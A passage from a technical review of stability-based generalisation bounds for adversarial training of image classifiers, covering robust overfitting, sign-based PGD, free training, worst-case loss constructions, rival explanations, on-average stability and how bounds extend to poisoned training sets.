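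The rate arises because training becomes unlikely to use the replaced example as n grows with T fixed. The recursion of Xiao and colleagues gives the same rate if we count kinks only after the runs have separated, because the kinks then contribute at most αηT²/(2n) to the distance for a convex loss. This bound falls as 1/n for fixed T, but for a fixed number of passes through the data it grows with n unless the step size shrinks. Counting steps more carefully is therefore enough to remove the constant term from the theorem, without any notion of expansiveness.

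### A bound that worsens as training becomes more stable

When the evaluation attack is sign-based PGD, Tian and Mao can't set c* to zero. Suppose that the two final models are never more than B apart, and let δ be the uniform argument stability. For large n their bound becomes

gap ≤ (1 − δ/B) · 2ε√d · L_x + a small remainder

This tends to a constant instead of zero, and the constant is larger when δ is smaller. Tian and Mao describe this as a tension between stability on one side and the radius and input dimension on the other. They add that the true gap may still vanish.

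The proof separates cases where the final models are more than c* apart from cases where they are closer. For the closer cases, it leaves out the distance and assumes that the attack sends the two perturbed images to opposite corners of the allowed range. A more stable algorithm produces more of these closer cases, which raises the bound. For the program that always answers "frog", the gap is zero, but the formula gives its highest value, about 3.5L_x on CIFAR-10.

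The true adversarial loss has the same gradient bound L as the ordinary loss, however far the worst-case input jumps. If PGD always comes within ρ of the true adversarial loss, the loss it finds on the same image differs between the two models by at most Lδ + ρ. For two nearly identical models, Lδ is close to zero, so the bound is roughly ρ, which may be far smaller than 3.5L_x. A large change in the perturbed image is harmless if both versions have nearly the same loss, but an inaccurate attack can still make the measured loss jump.

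Tian and Mao also state that the constant disappears if the mean squared distance between the final models falls faster than 1/n². Their proof sets c* to the mean distance minus an amount that shrinks more slowly than the root-mean-square distance. Since the mean distance cannot exceed the root-mean-square distance, c* is negative for large n and the proof fails.

### Replacing the sign function in experiments

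To test the role of expansiveness, Tian and Mao trained networks on CIFAR-10 with tanh(γx) in place of the sign function, for values of γ from 1 to 100,000. They otherwise followed the recipe of Rice and colleagues for 200 epochs. They measured errors on clean images, under the training attack, and under sign-based PGD.

Lower values of γ gave smaller gaps on all three measures, and the trend was similar on SVHN and CIFAR-100. At γ = 100,000, where tanh is almost the sign function, the usual robust overfitting set in after the first cut in step size, but it did not occur at γ = 10. With raw gradients, where the attack uses neither sign nor tanh, the gaps stayed small throughout training.

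But the networks trained with raw gradients or low γ remained vulnerable to sign-based PGD, even on their own training images. Their gap under that attack was small because they did badly on both training and test images.

Lowering γ in the experiment also makes the attack weaker, not just less expansive. If the gradient for some colour value is 0.001 and γ = 10, the tanh is about 0.01, so ten steps move the value by about 0.2/255, one fortieth of the allowed distance. Training then resembles ordinary training, which generalises well anyway. Tian and Mao suggest that the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training may be a side effect of the sign function, since clean test error fell as γ decreased. A weaker attack would also reduce clean test error. Separating the two explanations would require attacks that raise the training loss equally but differ in expansiveness.

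A second set of experiments has the same difficulty. Each attack step maximises a linear approximation of the loss within a small ball, and Tian and Mao vary the norm p that defines the ball. At p = ∞ the step uses the sign of the gradient, and at p = 1 it changes only the colour value with the largest gradient. Nearly all the attacks with p ≥ 1.3 led to gaps above 30 points, while the networks trained with p = 1 generalised well. Tian and Mao's lower bound suggests that expansiveness rises with p, and they attribute the trend to this. But ten steps at p = 1 can alter at most ten of the 3,072 colour values in an image, so the network again trains on almost clean images.

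### Updating the model and the perturbation together

Free adversarial training, which other researchers designed to save computation, limits how much the perturbation can adapt to the model. It processes each batch of images m times in a row instead of running a whole attack before each update. Each pass computes one set of gradients and uses them to update both the parameters and the perturbation, which carries over to the next pass. The perturbation therefore takes only one step per model update, and each new batch starts from a random perturbation.

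Cheng and colleagues prove stability bounds for this method and for training with a one-step attack, under L2 perturbations and with a training step size that decays as 1/t. Both bounds have the order

T^(λ/(λ+1)) / n

where λ is a constant that depends on the method and increases with ε. Their bound for standard training has the order (T/n)^(λ′/(λ′+1)), with its own constant λ′. For up to about one pass through the data, the first expression is smaller.

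The size of this advantage depends on how short the input gradient can be. The attack uses only the gradient's direction, and a tiny change in the model can reverse a very short gradient, which is the sign problem again. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient is never shorter than some r, which they put at about 0.001 in practice. With the other constants equal to 1, the one-step method has λ = 1 + ε/r. At their L2 radius of ε = 128/255, λ is about 500, and after one pass through 50,000 examples the bound is only about 2% below the bound for standard training.

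The measured difference is much larger. The table gives robust accuracy (%) against PGD for ResNet-18 networks that Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 epochs under L∞ attacks. "Free-4" means four passes per batch.

| Training | CIFAR-10 train | CIFAR-10 test | Gap | CIFAR-100 train | CIFAR-100 test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ten-step PGD | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 96.0 | 20.3 | 75.7 |
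| Free-2 | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 | 36.9 | 15.0 | 21.9 |
| Free-4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 | 52.9 | 22.4 | 30.5 |
| Free-8 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 11.8 |
| Free-10 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 7.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy is 44 points smaller for Free-8 than for standard training. Lower training accuracy accounts for 39.5 of those points and higher test accuracy for 4.5. Free-2 also has a small gap, but it has the lowest test accuracy in the table.

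Free training also did better against attacks that use only the model's outputs and against perturbations that Cheng and colleagues computed on another network, so the improvement in test accuracy doesn't seem to come from just making the gradients less useful to PGD. When they trained on subsets of 10,000 to 50,000 images, the generalization gap shrank faster with more data under free training than under standard training, as their theory predicts.

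However, the comparison is with standard training after robust overfitting has begun. Free-8 also trains on only an eighth as many fresh batches for the same number of updates, and its low training accuracy suggests it fitted the data much less closely. Rice and colleagues reached about 53% robust accuracy on a similar network by stopping PGD training early. Their setup differed in other ways, but the result does not settle whether simultaneous updates have any effect that early stopping doesn't.

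### Random noise instead of an attack

In training with random noise, the perturbation does not depend on the model, so two runs that add the same noise to the same image produce identical perturbed images, however much their parameters differ. The expansiveness is therefore zero, and if the ordinary loss is smooth, the stability bounds for ordinary training apply.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares such training with adversarial training across 229 models. It measures accuracy under PGD and how often a correctly classified image stays correct under random noise. The table gives its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The random noise changes each colour value by up to 0.03, about 8/255.

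| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Gap under PGD | Correct under noise | Gap under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 6.24 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 99.12 | 4.83 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 49.46 | 25.02 | 99.63 | 11.4 |

The noise-trained network has almost no gap under PGD because it fails on nearly every image in both sets. Its gap under noise is more informative and is less than half the PGD network's. These noise gaps must also count images that the network misclassifies without noise, since 4.83 and 99.12 add up to more than 100%. Part of the difference therefore reflects how well each network generalises on clean images.

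*PRBench* explains the smaller gaps with a proposition that training on random perturbations keeps the loss smooth and so avoids the kink term. This is true for plain noise, because an average of smooth losses is smooth. The proposition also covers CVaR, which averages the loss over the worst fraction of random perturbations, but it is false for CVaR. For example, if the loss is θu, with the noise u uniform between −ε and ε, its average over the worst half of the noise is ε|θ|/2, which has a kink at θ = 0. In the benchmark, the CVaR network reached 33.45% accuracy under PGD with a gap of only 1.13 points, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%.

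Noise training takes 3 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for PGD training. But PGD training protects better even against random noise, especially beyond the radius used in training. With noise at four times that radius, 94.85% of the PGD network's correct predictions stayed correct, compared with 70.48% for the network trained on uniform noise.

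## Checking the bounds against worst-case constructions and training curves

Proving that adversarial training is unstable requires a lower bound, because an upper bound only limits how far apart two training runs can move. A lower bound comes from constructing a specific loss and a pair of neighbouring datasets for which the runs move far apart. These examples are artificial, so researchers also compare the bounds with the accuracy of real networks during training.

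### A loss that separates two runs

Bassily and colleagues construct such an example for convex losses with kinks. The model has m parameters, all starting at zero, and there are two kinds of training example. A common example has the loss

max(0, θ₁ − ν, …, θₘ − ν)

where ν is a tiny positive number. An odd example has the loss −κ(θ₁ + … + θₘ), where κ is also small. One dataset consists of n common examples. Its neighbour has n − 1 common examples and one odd one.

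The run on the first dataset stays at θ = 0, because every θᵢ − ν is negative there and so the loss and its gradient are both 0. The run on the second dataset also stays at zero until the algorithm picks the odd example. That step raises every parameter by ακ, which puts them all above the threshold ν if ακ > ν. On the next common example, the parameters tie for the maximum, and the algorithm may follow the gradient of any one of them, say θ₁. This step lowers θ₁ by α and leaves the others unchanged. Since θ₁ is now well below the threshold, the next step lowers θ₂, the one after that θ₃, and so on.

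For example, let m = 100, α = 0.1, κ = 0.01 and ν = 0.0005. The odd example moves every parameter from 0 to 0.001, which puts the two runs 0.01 apart. The next hundred steps, on examples that both datasets share, move the parameters one by one from 0.001 to −0.099 and increase the distance to 0.99.

Each of these steps changes a different parameter, so the steps are orthogonal and k of them produce a distance of about α√k. The growth stops once no parameter is above the threshold, so the example needs about as many parameters as steps. Real networks easily have that many. A ResNet-18, for example, has about 11 million. Averaging the parameters over the run reduces the distance only by a constant factor.

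For losses with gradients of length at most 1, Bassily and colleagues obtain an expected distance of at least the order of

min(1, T/n) · α√T + αT/n

The factor min(1, T/n) accounts for the time before training reaches the example that differs between the two training sets. The second term comes from a separate argument based on known limits to how well any algorithm can learn from n examples. With the values used earlier (α = 0.01, n = T = 50,000) and enough parameters, the construction produces an expected distance of about 1.0, while the upper bound is 4.5. The upper bound for convex losses with kinks of any size is therefore at most a little over four times too high.

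### An attack can create the same kinks

Bassily and colleagues build the kinks directly into the loss. In adversarial training, the ordinary loss may be smooth, with all the kinks coming from the attack. For this case, Xing and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order on the distance between the two runs, for some radius ε and some differentiable loss that is convex in the parameters.

A small example shows how an attack can do this. Suppose a common example has the input x = 0, with m coordinates, and the ordinary loss

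g(θ; x) = c · Σᵢ xᵢ²(θᵢ − ν)

The clean loss is linear in θ, so it has no kinks in the parameters. An L2 attacker with radius ε can divide a total squared length of ε² among the coordinates. The attacker maximizes the loss by putting all of it on the coordinate with the largest θᵢ − ν, or none if every θᵢ − ν is negative. The adversarial loss is therefore cε² · max(0, θ₁ − ν, …, θₘ − ν), which is the loss of Bassily and colleagues multiplied by cε². The label can mark the odd example, whose loss does not depend on its input.

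Without the attack, the loss on a common example is zero for every θ, and only the odd example moves the model. In the numerical example, ordinary training would separate the runs by 0.01 each time it used the odd example. Adversarial training with cε² = 1 separates them by 0.99 after using that example once.

Xing and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training is correct as a comparison of worst cases, but it doesn't hold for every loss. In one-parameter logistic regression with inputs of size 1 and ε = 1.2, the adversarial loss on every example is lowest at θ = 0. With a step size of 0.01, a run that starts at θ = 0 stays within about 0.011 of that point, so two such runs are never more than about 0.02 apart, however long training lasts.

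### How the size of the kinks enters

The lower bound of Xing and colleagues does not depend explicitly on ε. Xiao and colleagues multiply the maximum in the construction by η, the size of the kinks, so each step on a common example moves the model by αη instead of α. They obtain a distance of order ηα√T + LαT/n.

The proof has two gaps. The theorem is stated for stochastic training, but the proof follows full-batch training, in which every step uses the example that differs between the two training sets with weight 1/n. For stochastic training, the first term needs the factor min(1, T/n), because the two runs are still identical after T steps with probability at least 1 − T/n. The proof also uses a loss that is not derived from an attack. The quadratic example above fills the second gap. Its parameter gradient changes by at most 2cε per unit of change in the input, so L_z = 2cε, and the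 multiplier cε² equals L_zε/2, or η/4. An attack on a smooth loss can therefore produce a distance of order ηα√T.

The table gives the published results for convex losses without constants.

| Assumption about the adversarial loss | Upper bound on the distance | Lower bound for some loss |
|---|---|---|
| convex, stochastic training | min(1, T/n) · Lα√T + LαT/n | same order |
| convex and approximately smooth | ηαT + LαT/n | ηα√T + LαT/n, full-batch training |

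### What "there exists a loss" leaves open

The constructed losses differ from real training in several important ways. Bassily and colleagues concede that their construction fails when the parameters start at random values, because both runs then begin by lowering the same parameters in the same order. The training example that differs between the runs shifts all the parameters equally, so it doesn't change which one is largest, and only the few parameters just below the threshold respond differently. Randomly rotating the loss doesn't fix this, because the resulting lower bound is uninformative. Neural networks start from random weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

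The order of the quantifiers also matters. The loss must depend on the step size and the number of steps, since ν must be smaller than ακ and the number of parameters must grow with T. A theorem of this form shows that no better upper bound can hold for all convex losses, but it doesn't set a minimum distance for cross-entropy on photographs.

A large distance between parameters need not mean a large difference in loss. In the example with 100 parameters, both models have a loss of 0 on the common examples at the end of training. On the odd example their losses are 0 and about 0.1, and a smaller κ would bring them closer. Uniform stability is defined over all possible test points, so one can add a third kind of example, present in neither dataset, with the loss −(θ₁ + … + θₘ)/√m, on which the two models' losses differ by 0.99. But if the data source never produces such examples, they don't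 affect the generalisation gap. The lower bounds therefore show that uniform stability can be poor, but not whether the robust generalisation gap is large.

### Comparing the upper bounds

The bound of Xiao and colleagues depends on ε, but it grows as T, while the older bound grows as √T. Ignoring constants, ηαT is larger than Lα√T once T exceeds (L/η)². For L = L_z = 1 and ε = 8/255, this happens after 254 steps, which is less than one pass through CIFAR-10 (391 steps in batches of 128 images). With the constants from the proofs, it happens after about 1,000 steps.

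Both bounds hold for a convex, approximately smooth loss, so the smaller one is the better guarantee. At 50,000 steps, the older bound is smaller for every radius above about 1.1/255. The better guarantee is therefore 4.5 at both ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. Robust overfitting is mild at 2/255 and severe at 8/255, so the published bounds together don't account for the difference that Xiao and colleagues set out to explain.

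This problem can be fixed, because the inequality that Xiao and colleagues prove for approximately smooth losses implies a stronger bound than the one they draw from it. Suppose the gradients of the two models on a shared example differ by a vector of length u. A step adds α²u² to the squared distance between the models and subtracts 2α times the inner product of the gradient difference and the parameter difference. When u is larger than η, their inequality makes this inner product at least (u − η)²/β. Since α is at most 1/β, the squared distance grows by at most

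α² [ u² − 2(u − η)² ]

This expression is largest at u = 2η, where it equals 2α²η². When u is at most η, convexity alone limits the growth to α²η². A shared step therefore adds at most 2α²η² to the squared distance. Each use of the replaced example adds at most 2αL to the distance itself, as before, which gives

E[δ_T] ≤ √2 · ηα√T + 2LαT/n

In the running example, the bound on the gap falls from 31.4 to 0.22, of which the kinks contribute 0.20. The bound is proportional to ε apart from the small second term, and it grows with √T. The lower bound also grows with √T, so this is the correct worst-case rate for convex losses. The kinks still contribute about ten times as much as the replaced example, down from about 1,600 times in the earlier bound.

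The value 0.22 is much lower than the chance-level loss of 2.3 for ten classes, so this is the first bound in the example that would be useful. But it assumes L = L_z = 1. With L_z = 28, the value for a linear classifier under an L∞ attack, the same formula gives 5.6 even if L stays at 1. The bound also assumes convexity, which doesn't hold for deep networks.

### More examples with the same number of steps

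The kink term in the bound of Xiao and colleagues doesn't contain n, but for stochastic training with a fixed number of steps T, the expected distance still tends to zero as n grows. If training takes 5,000 steps, each on a single image, the chance of ever using the replaced image is at most 10% with 50,000 images and at most 1% with 500,000. This is why the lower bound of Xing and colleagues contains the factor min(1, T/n). Bassily and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same factor.

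In full-batch training, every step uses the replaced example, so the factor disappears. Even so, the lower bound holds for all n only if the loss changes with n. Each step raises the parameters by only ακ/n, so crossing the threshold takes about νn/(ακ) steps, or n/2 when ν = 0.0005 and ακ = 0.001. With a fixed loss of this kind and a fixed number of steps, the parameters don't reach the threshold once the dataset is large enough, so the kinks have no effect.

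None of this helps much in analyzing robust overfitting, because standard adversarial training makes about 200 passes through the data and has used every image by the end of the first. P passes over n images take T = Pn single-image steps, so the kink term is of order ηα√(Pn). This grows with n unless the step size shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

### Training curves at different radii

Xiao and colleagues compared their bounds with the behavior of adversarially trained networks on four datasets. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, they trained a PreActResNet-18, largely following the training procedure of Rice and colleagues. For ImageNet, they took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Mądry's group and trained it for another 50 epochs. Robust overfitting appeared on all four datasets. On the three smaller ones, where training used the usual step-size schedule, it began around epoch 100,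 at the first cut in step size.

That schedule makes it hard to separate the effect of training time from that of step size. A second set of experiments on the three smaller datasets therefore used a constant step size of 0.01, with perturbation radii of ε = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (out of 255). After robust test accuracy peaked, it fell faster at larger radii. In this phase, the gap between training and test performance also became much larger than the remaining training error, as the kink term comes to dominate the theoretical bound when T is large.

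Xiao and colleagues say the decline lies between order ε√T and order εT, the rates of their lower and upper bounds. It looked close to εT at ε = 2/255 and closer to ε√T at large radii. They present this as agreement with the theory and leave the difference between small and large radii as an open problem.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it includes no error bars or fitted exponents, and a decline that starts off steadily and then slows down will usually look like something between √T and T. Only the upper end of the range is a prediction. The lower bound shows that some convex loss separates the runs at the rate √T, which doesn't imply that a real network should decline at least that fast. Under the improved bound above, the upper end for convex losses is also √T, so an almost linear decline at ε = 2/255 could not continue indefinitely. Networks aren't convex, so this doesn't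 refute the theory, but the training curves no longer match the bounds.

A simpler reason may also explain why the decline slows at large radii: accuracy can't fall below zero, whereas the theoretical bounds on the loss can grow without limit. A network that starts with lower robust accuracy and loses it quickly has to level off sooner, so its curve bends more.

### Whether a matching trend confirms the mechanism

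The stability account attributes overfitting to kinks that grow with ε. But a larger ε also makes the training images harder to fit, lowers the peak accuracy, increases the curvature of the loss and changes which features the network can rely on. Any explanation in which a stronger attack causes more overfitting would imply the same ordering of the curves.

The ordering also does not extend to larger radii. Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at three radii and compared robust test accuracy at the best epoch with robust test accuracy at the end of training.

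| ε | Best epoch (%) | End of training (%) | Drop (points) | Drop as share of best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12 |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10 |

The decline in test accuracy shrinks in percentage points as the radius ε grows, and hardly changes relative to the peak. This doesn't contradict an upper bound, which permits any smaller value, and the gap between training and test accuracy may behave differently from the decline. But attributing robust overfitting to kinks that grow with ε doesn't explain why the decline in percentage points shrinks.

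A more basic difficulty is that two runs can drift apart without creating a generalisation gap. The expected gap is the average amount by which the loss on an example rises when training leaves that example out. If the kinks push the two models apart in directions unrelated to the replaced image, the loss on it will rise about as often as it falls, and the changes cancel. Networks trained from different random seeds also end up far apart in parameter space, but usually have similar test accuracy. For the kinks to cause the gap, the drift must consistently raise the loss on the image left out. The worst-case proofs don't show that it does, because they treat all drift as harmful.

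A direct test would change the size of the kinks while keeping the radius, attack strength and training accuracy fixed. Tian and Mao came closest when they replaced the sign function in PGD with a smooth one, but they also weakened the attack. One could also train pairs of networks on neighbouring datasets and check whether the networks in each pair separate mostly at steps where the attack jumps from one perturbation to another.

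### Other explanations of robust overfitting

The swapping proof shows that any correct explanation of the gap must also explain why the loss on an example depends on whether that example is in the training set, but the cause of this dependence is disputed.

**Sharp minima.** One explanation is that late in training the network settles where the adversarial loss curves steeply in the parameters. The loss on new images has a slightly different shape from the training loss, and in a steep region that small difference can raise the loss substantially. The measurements by Liu and colleagues fit this account, since the sharpest curvature increased with ε. Wei and colleagues list penalties that favour flat regions among the techniques researchers use against robust overfitting. However, curvature is an unreliable measure on its own. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by ten and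 dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the curvature but leaves every prediction the same. The account is closer to an extension of the stability analysis than an alternative to it, because a steep loss turns the same distance between two models into a larger difference in loss.

**Hard or mislabelled examples.** Lee and Chung blame training images that they call robustly unlearnable. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and evaluated every network at its best epoch. An image is robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the large WRN-34-10.

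They argue that a network can fit these images only by memorising irrelevant details, which then interfere with what it has learned from other images. In their theoretical model, some images contain a useful feature that the network can't represent, so fitting their labels means fitting noise. They also trained networks on the predictions of a teacher network instead of fixed labels. Using the teacher from its best epoch reduced overfitting, but using it from the end of training made overfitting worse. Their theory attributes this to the teacher's confidence, since a student needs to memorise less of an unlearnable image to match an uncertain prediction.

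The consistency across seeds and methods is good evidence that these images are hard, but it is less clear that they account for most of the overfitting. The 5,217 images are about 10% of the training set, so fitting all of them adds at most 10 points to training accuracy, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured a gap of 51 points after standard PGD training of a ResNet-18. The rest must come from the damage that memorisation does elsewhere, or from the roughly 23,000 images that some of the 60 networks classified correctly and others did not. Larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images, yet Rice and colleagues found that wider networks also lose accuracy late in training.

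Wrong labels would have a similar effect. Some images are mislabeled from the start, and an attack can change others so much that their original labels no longer fit. Wei and colleagues mention label noise among the existing explanations. Label noise would become more common as ε grows, which matches the trend up to 8/255 but not the smaller declines at 12/255 and 16/255.

In the recursion, memorisation concerns the steps that use the replaced example, while the kink explanation concerns the steps on all the others. If memorisation is the main cause, removing a hard image and retraining should therefore change the loss mostly on that image and close look-alikes, whereas if the kinks are the main cause, removing any image should change the loss on many unrelated ones.

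A network with limited expressive power may be large enough to resist attacks around 50,000 training images but too small to do so for every image from the same source. The number of unlearnable images falls by more than 80% from the smallest to the largest of the four architectures, which supports this idea. Limited size helps explain why the peak is low, but it can't by itself explain the decline after the peak, because the network has the same number of parameters at epoch 200 as at epoch 108, when it did better.

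**The law of robustness.** This law concerns how rapidly a model's output must vary with its input if it fits noisy training data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect it to the robust generalisation gap for the squared loss and an L2 attack. Let Λ be the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, σ² the variance of the label noise and R the model's training loss without an attack. The attack can raise the error on a training example by at most Λε, so the adversarial training loss is at most (√R + Λε)². On new data, no model can have an expected loss below σ². Subtracting gives

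gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Λε)²

Unlike the bounds from stability, this is a lower bound on the gap itself, for every model of this kind. If σ² = 0.04, R = 0, Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.03. But the bound is 0.04 without any attack, and it falls as ε grows. It shows that fitting noise creates a gap in both ordinary and adversarial training, but it doesn't explain why the gap would be larger in adversarial training. The bound is uninformative if the labels contain no noise.

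More and colleagues then use the gap to bound Λ from below, and find that Λ must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), where d is the number of input values. Earlier work without an attack found the same rate. For functions with a small loss, their bound also depends on ε. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the factor n^(1/d) is about 1.004. Increasing the dataset to 300 million images raises it only to 1.006, so the rate hardly matters for images of this size.

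Adversarial training treats attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the cross-entropy loss and the defender minimises it. A real attacker wants a wrong label, which the perturbation with the highest loss doesn't always produce. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and two others with 0.30 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second fools the classifier. An attack that maximises the loss perfectly would choose the first, and the network would train on an image it already classifies correctly.

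In a non-zero-sum formulation, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most favours some wrong class, and the defender minimises the loss at that perturbation. If the mismatch causes robust overfitting, this training should prevent the decline even with perturbations of the same size. The argument doesn't explain why the mismatch would cause harm only late in training.

**Cross-class features.** Wei and colleagues explain the timing with features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to distinguish a truck from a frog, but they also raise the score for "car". Early in training, when the adversarial loss is high, the network benefits from using shared features. Once the loss is low, the higher score for the wrong class makes it harder to reduce the loss further, and the network replaces the shared features with ones specific to a single class.

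To measure this, they recorded how much each internal feature contributes to the correct class's score on attacked test images, and averaged the contributions for each class. They then computed the similarity between the averages for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. At ε = 8/255, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best epoch, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. The same fall appeared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with L2 attacks, and in a vision transformer. It didn't appear at ε = 2/255, where there is little overfitting, or when a teacher network supplied softer labels, which also reduced the overfitting.

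This account also fits the reversal at large radii. At ε = 16/255, the total reached only 17.5 at the best epoch and fell to 8.4, so the network had fewer shared features to lose. But the measure doesn't determine robust accuracy. At ε = 8/255, the total was much lower at the end of training than at epoch 10, yet robust accuracy was higher, 42.5% against 36.9%. The evidence is a correlation across epochs, and something else that changes late in training could affect both quantities.

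Their theory is also limited as an explanation of the robust generalisation gap, which is the difference in performance between training images and new ones. It proves that, for a linear classifier with three classes, minimising the adversarial loss above a certain ε removes the shared features even though they would improve robust accuracy. This loss is the expected loss over the whole data distribution, so the classifier would drop the features even with unlimited training data. The theorem therefore describes a conflict between low loss and high accuracy.

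## Repeating the analysis for a given data distribution, clean or poisoned

Worst-case stability bounds don't depend on the data distribution, so they are the same for clean and poisoned photographs. On-average stability bounds can differ between the two because they average over datasets and replacement examples drawn from the distribution.

### Ordinary training

For a smooth convex loss, the worst-case proof adds 2αL to the distance between the two runs each time training uses the replaced example, where L is the largest possible gradient length. Kuzborskij and Lampert instead use the average gradient length along the run.

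They split each gradient into the average gradient over the distribution and the individual example's deviation from it. The mean square of the deviations is at most σ², the gradient variance. The average gradient cannot stay long for many steps, because following it lowers the expected loss R(θ). That loss can fall by at most r, the difference between its value at the start and the lowest possible value. If no step size exceeds 1/β, then

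Σ αₜ E‖∇R(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2r + βσ² Σ αₜ²

With step sizes of c/√t, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap has the order

( √(cr) · T^(1/4) + cσ√T ) / n

The worst-case bound for the same step sizes is of order √T/n. The average-case bound is therefore much smaller if the run starts near the best parameters and different examples have similar gradients. Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest using this to choose between several pre-trained models, which for a convex loss means starting from the model with the lowest loss on the new training set.

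The bound is still loose because the proof adds the lengths of the two gradients at the replaced example, even though they may point in the same direction. If every example had the same gradient, replacing one would change nothing, but the bound would still include the term with r.

The argument also requires each example to be new to the model, so it covers only one pass through the data. On a second pass, the parameters already depend on the example, so its expected gradient no longer equals the average gradient over the distribution. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) develops methods to handle this dependence in a variant of ordinary gradient descent. The restriction is serious for adversarial training because robust overfitting usually sets in after about a hundred passes.

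### Adversarial training

Wang and colleagues carry the argument over to adversarial training, so that r and σ now refer to the adversarial loss. For a convex, approximately smooth loss and a constant step size, they obtain

gap ≤ ηLαT + (2αLT/n) · ((1 + √2)σ + 2√(ηL)) + 4L√(αrT)/n

where η = 2L_zε is the size of the kinks. The table evaluates this bound for the earlier example, with L = L_z = 1, ε = 8/255, α = 0.01 and n = T = 50,000. It also assumes σ = 0.5 and r = 2.3, the fall in loss from a uniform guess over ten classes to a perfect fit.

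| Part of the bound | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ηLαT | kinks, on shared examples | 31.4 |
| 2(1 + √2)αLTσ/n | gradient variance | 0.024 |
| 4αLT√(ηL)/n | kinks, through longer gradients | 0.010 |
| 4L√(αrT)/n | starting risk | 0.003 |

The parts that depend on the data add up to less than 0.1% of the total, so moving to an easier dataset or a better starting point would hardly change the bound. In this case the bound is slightly higher than the worst-case bound of Xiao and colleagues, in which the replaced training example contributes 0.02. Wang and colleagues describe their bound as at least as good as the worst-case ones, which is true only up to constant factors.

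The ε term remains because the averaging affects only the steps on the replaced example. On a shared example, the proof still assumes that the attack's worst-case input jumps across the whole allowed range at every step. The sharper squared-distance argument from the previous section would reduce the ε term to 0.20, but it would still be the largest part. Reducing it further would require averaging over the data how often and how far the worst-case input actually jumps between two nearby models.

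At ε = 0 the kink terms disappear, and the bound depends on the data again. If the gradient variance is also negligible, the bound in the example is 0.003, about a seventh of the worst-case value for ordinary training.

### Curvature at the starting point

When the loss is not convex, a shared step can multiply the distance between two models by up to 1 + αβ, where β reflects the loss's sharpest curvature anywhere. Kuzborskij and Lampert replace β with a smaller number γ if the loss curves gently where training starts. This γ is roughly the average curvature at the starting point plus an allowance for how much the curvature may change as the model moves away. The allowance grows with r and σ because the model can move further when either is larger.

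Wang and colleagues add another term proportional to ε because the curvature of the adversarial loss can change abruptly when the worst-case input jumps. Their bound has the same form as the worst-case bound for non-convex losses, with γ in place of β and the expected adversarial test loss in place of the largest possible loss B. The kink size η again appears without a factor of 1/n.

The proof assumes that the adversarial loss has second derivatives everywhere, which strictly speaking excludes the kinks. It also requires step sizes of c/t with c at most 1/(8(β ln T)²). For β = 1 and T = 50,000, c can be at most 0.0011, so the step sizes sum to at most 0.012. With L = 1, the loss on any example can then fall by at most 0.012 during the whole run, so the theorem covers only runs in which the model learns almost nothing.

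A similar condition affects the main experiment of Kuzborskij and Lampert. They trained a small convolutional network with 18,000 parameters on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found their bound about ten times lower than the worst-case one. Starting from a partly trained network lowered it further. But they estimated β at about 1,692, and for a run of a few hundred steps their theorem would require c to be below a billionth. They used c = 0.001, so the experiment compares the two formulas outside the range in which the new one is proved.

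For several passes, Wang and colleagues use β again, and their bound depends on the data only through the expected adversarial test loss. If this loss is 1.15, half the value of B used earlier, and the other constants are the same as in the earlier non-convex example, the bound after one pass falls from 0.76 to 0.54. However, the gap cannot exceed the test loss, because the training loss is not negative. The bound is therefore useless once it exceeds 1.15, which happens after about five passes, compared with about nine for the worst-case bound.

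### From one changed example to many

Someone who tampers with a training set will usually change more than one example. Worst-case stability extends to this case by the triangle inequality. We can turn a clean dataset into one with k replacements by replacing one example at a time. Each replacement moves the trained model by at most the uniform argument stability, so k replacements move it by at most k times that amount. For example, altering 1% of 50,000 examples multiplies the bound by 500.

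On-average stability does not extend in this way because it describes replacements drawn from the data distribution. In a poisoning attack, the attacker chooses the replacements, and the intermediate datasets in the chain already contain the attacker's examples.

The guarantee is rarely useful. In the example for smooth convex losses, the guarantee for ordinary training allows the loss to change by 0.02 after one replacement and by 10 after 500, which is more than four times the chance-level loss of 2.3. Keeping the change below 0.1 would limit the attacker to five images. For adversarial training, multiplying the bound of Xiao and colleagues by 500 gives a bound of about 15,700.

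Much of that last figure comes from the triangle inequality itself, which counts the kinks on shared examples 500 times. Running the recursion once, with a probability of k/n of using a replaced example at each step, gives

L · αT · ( (1 − k/n)η + 2Lk/n )

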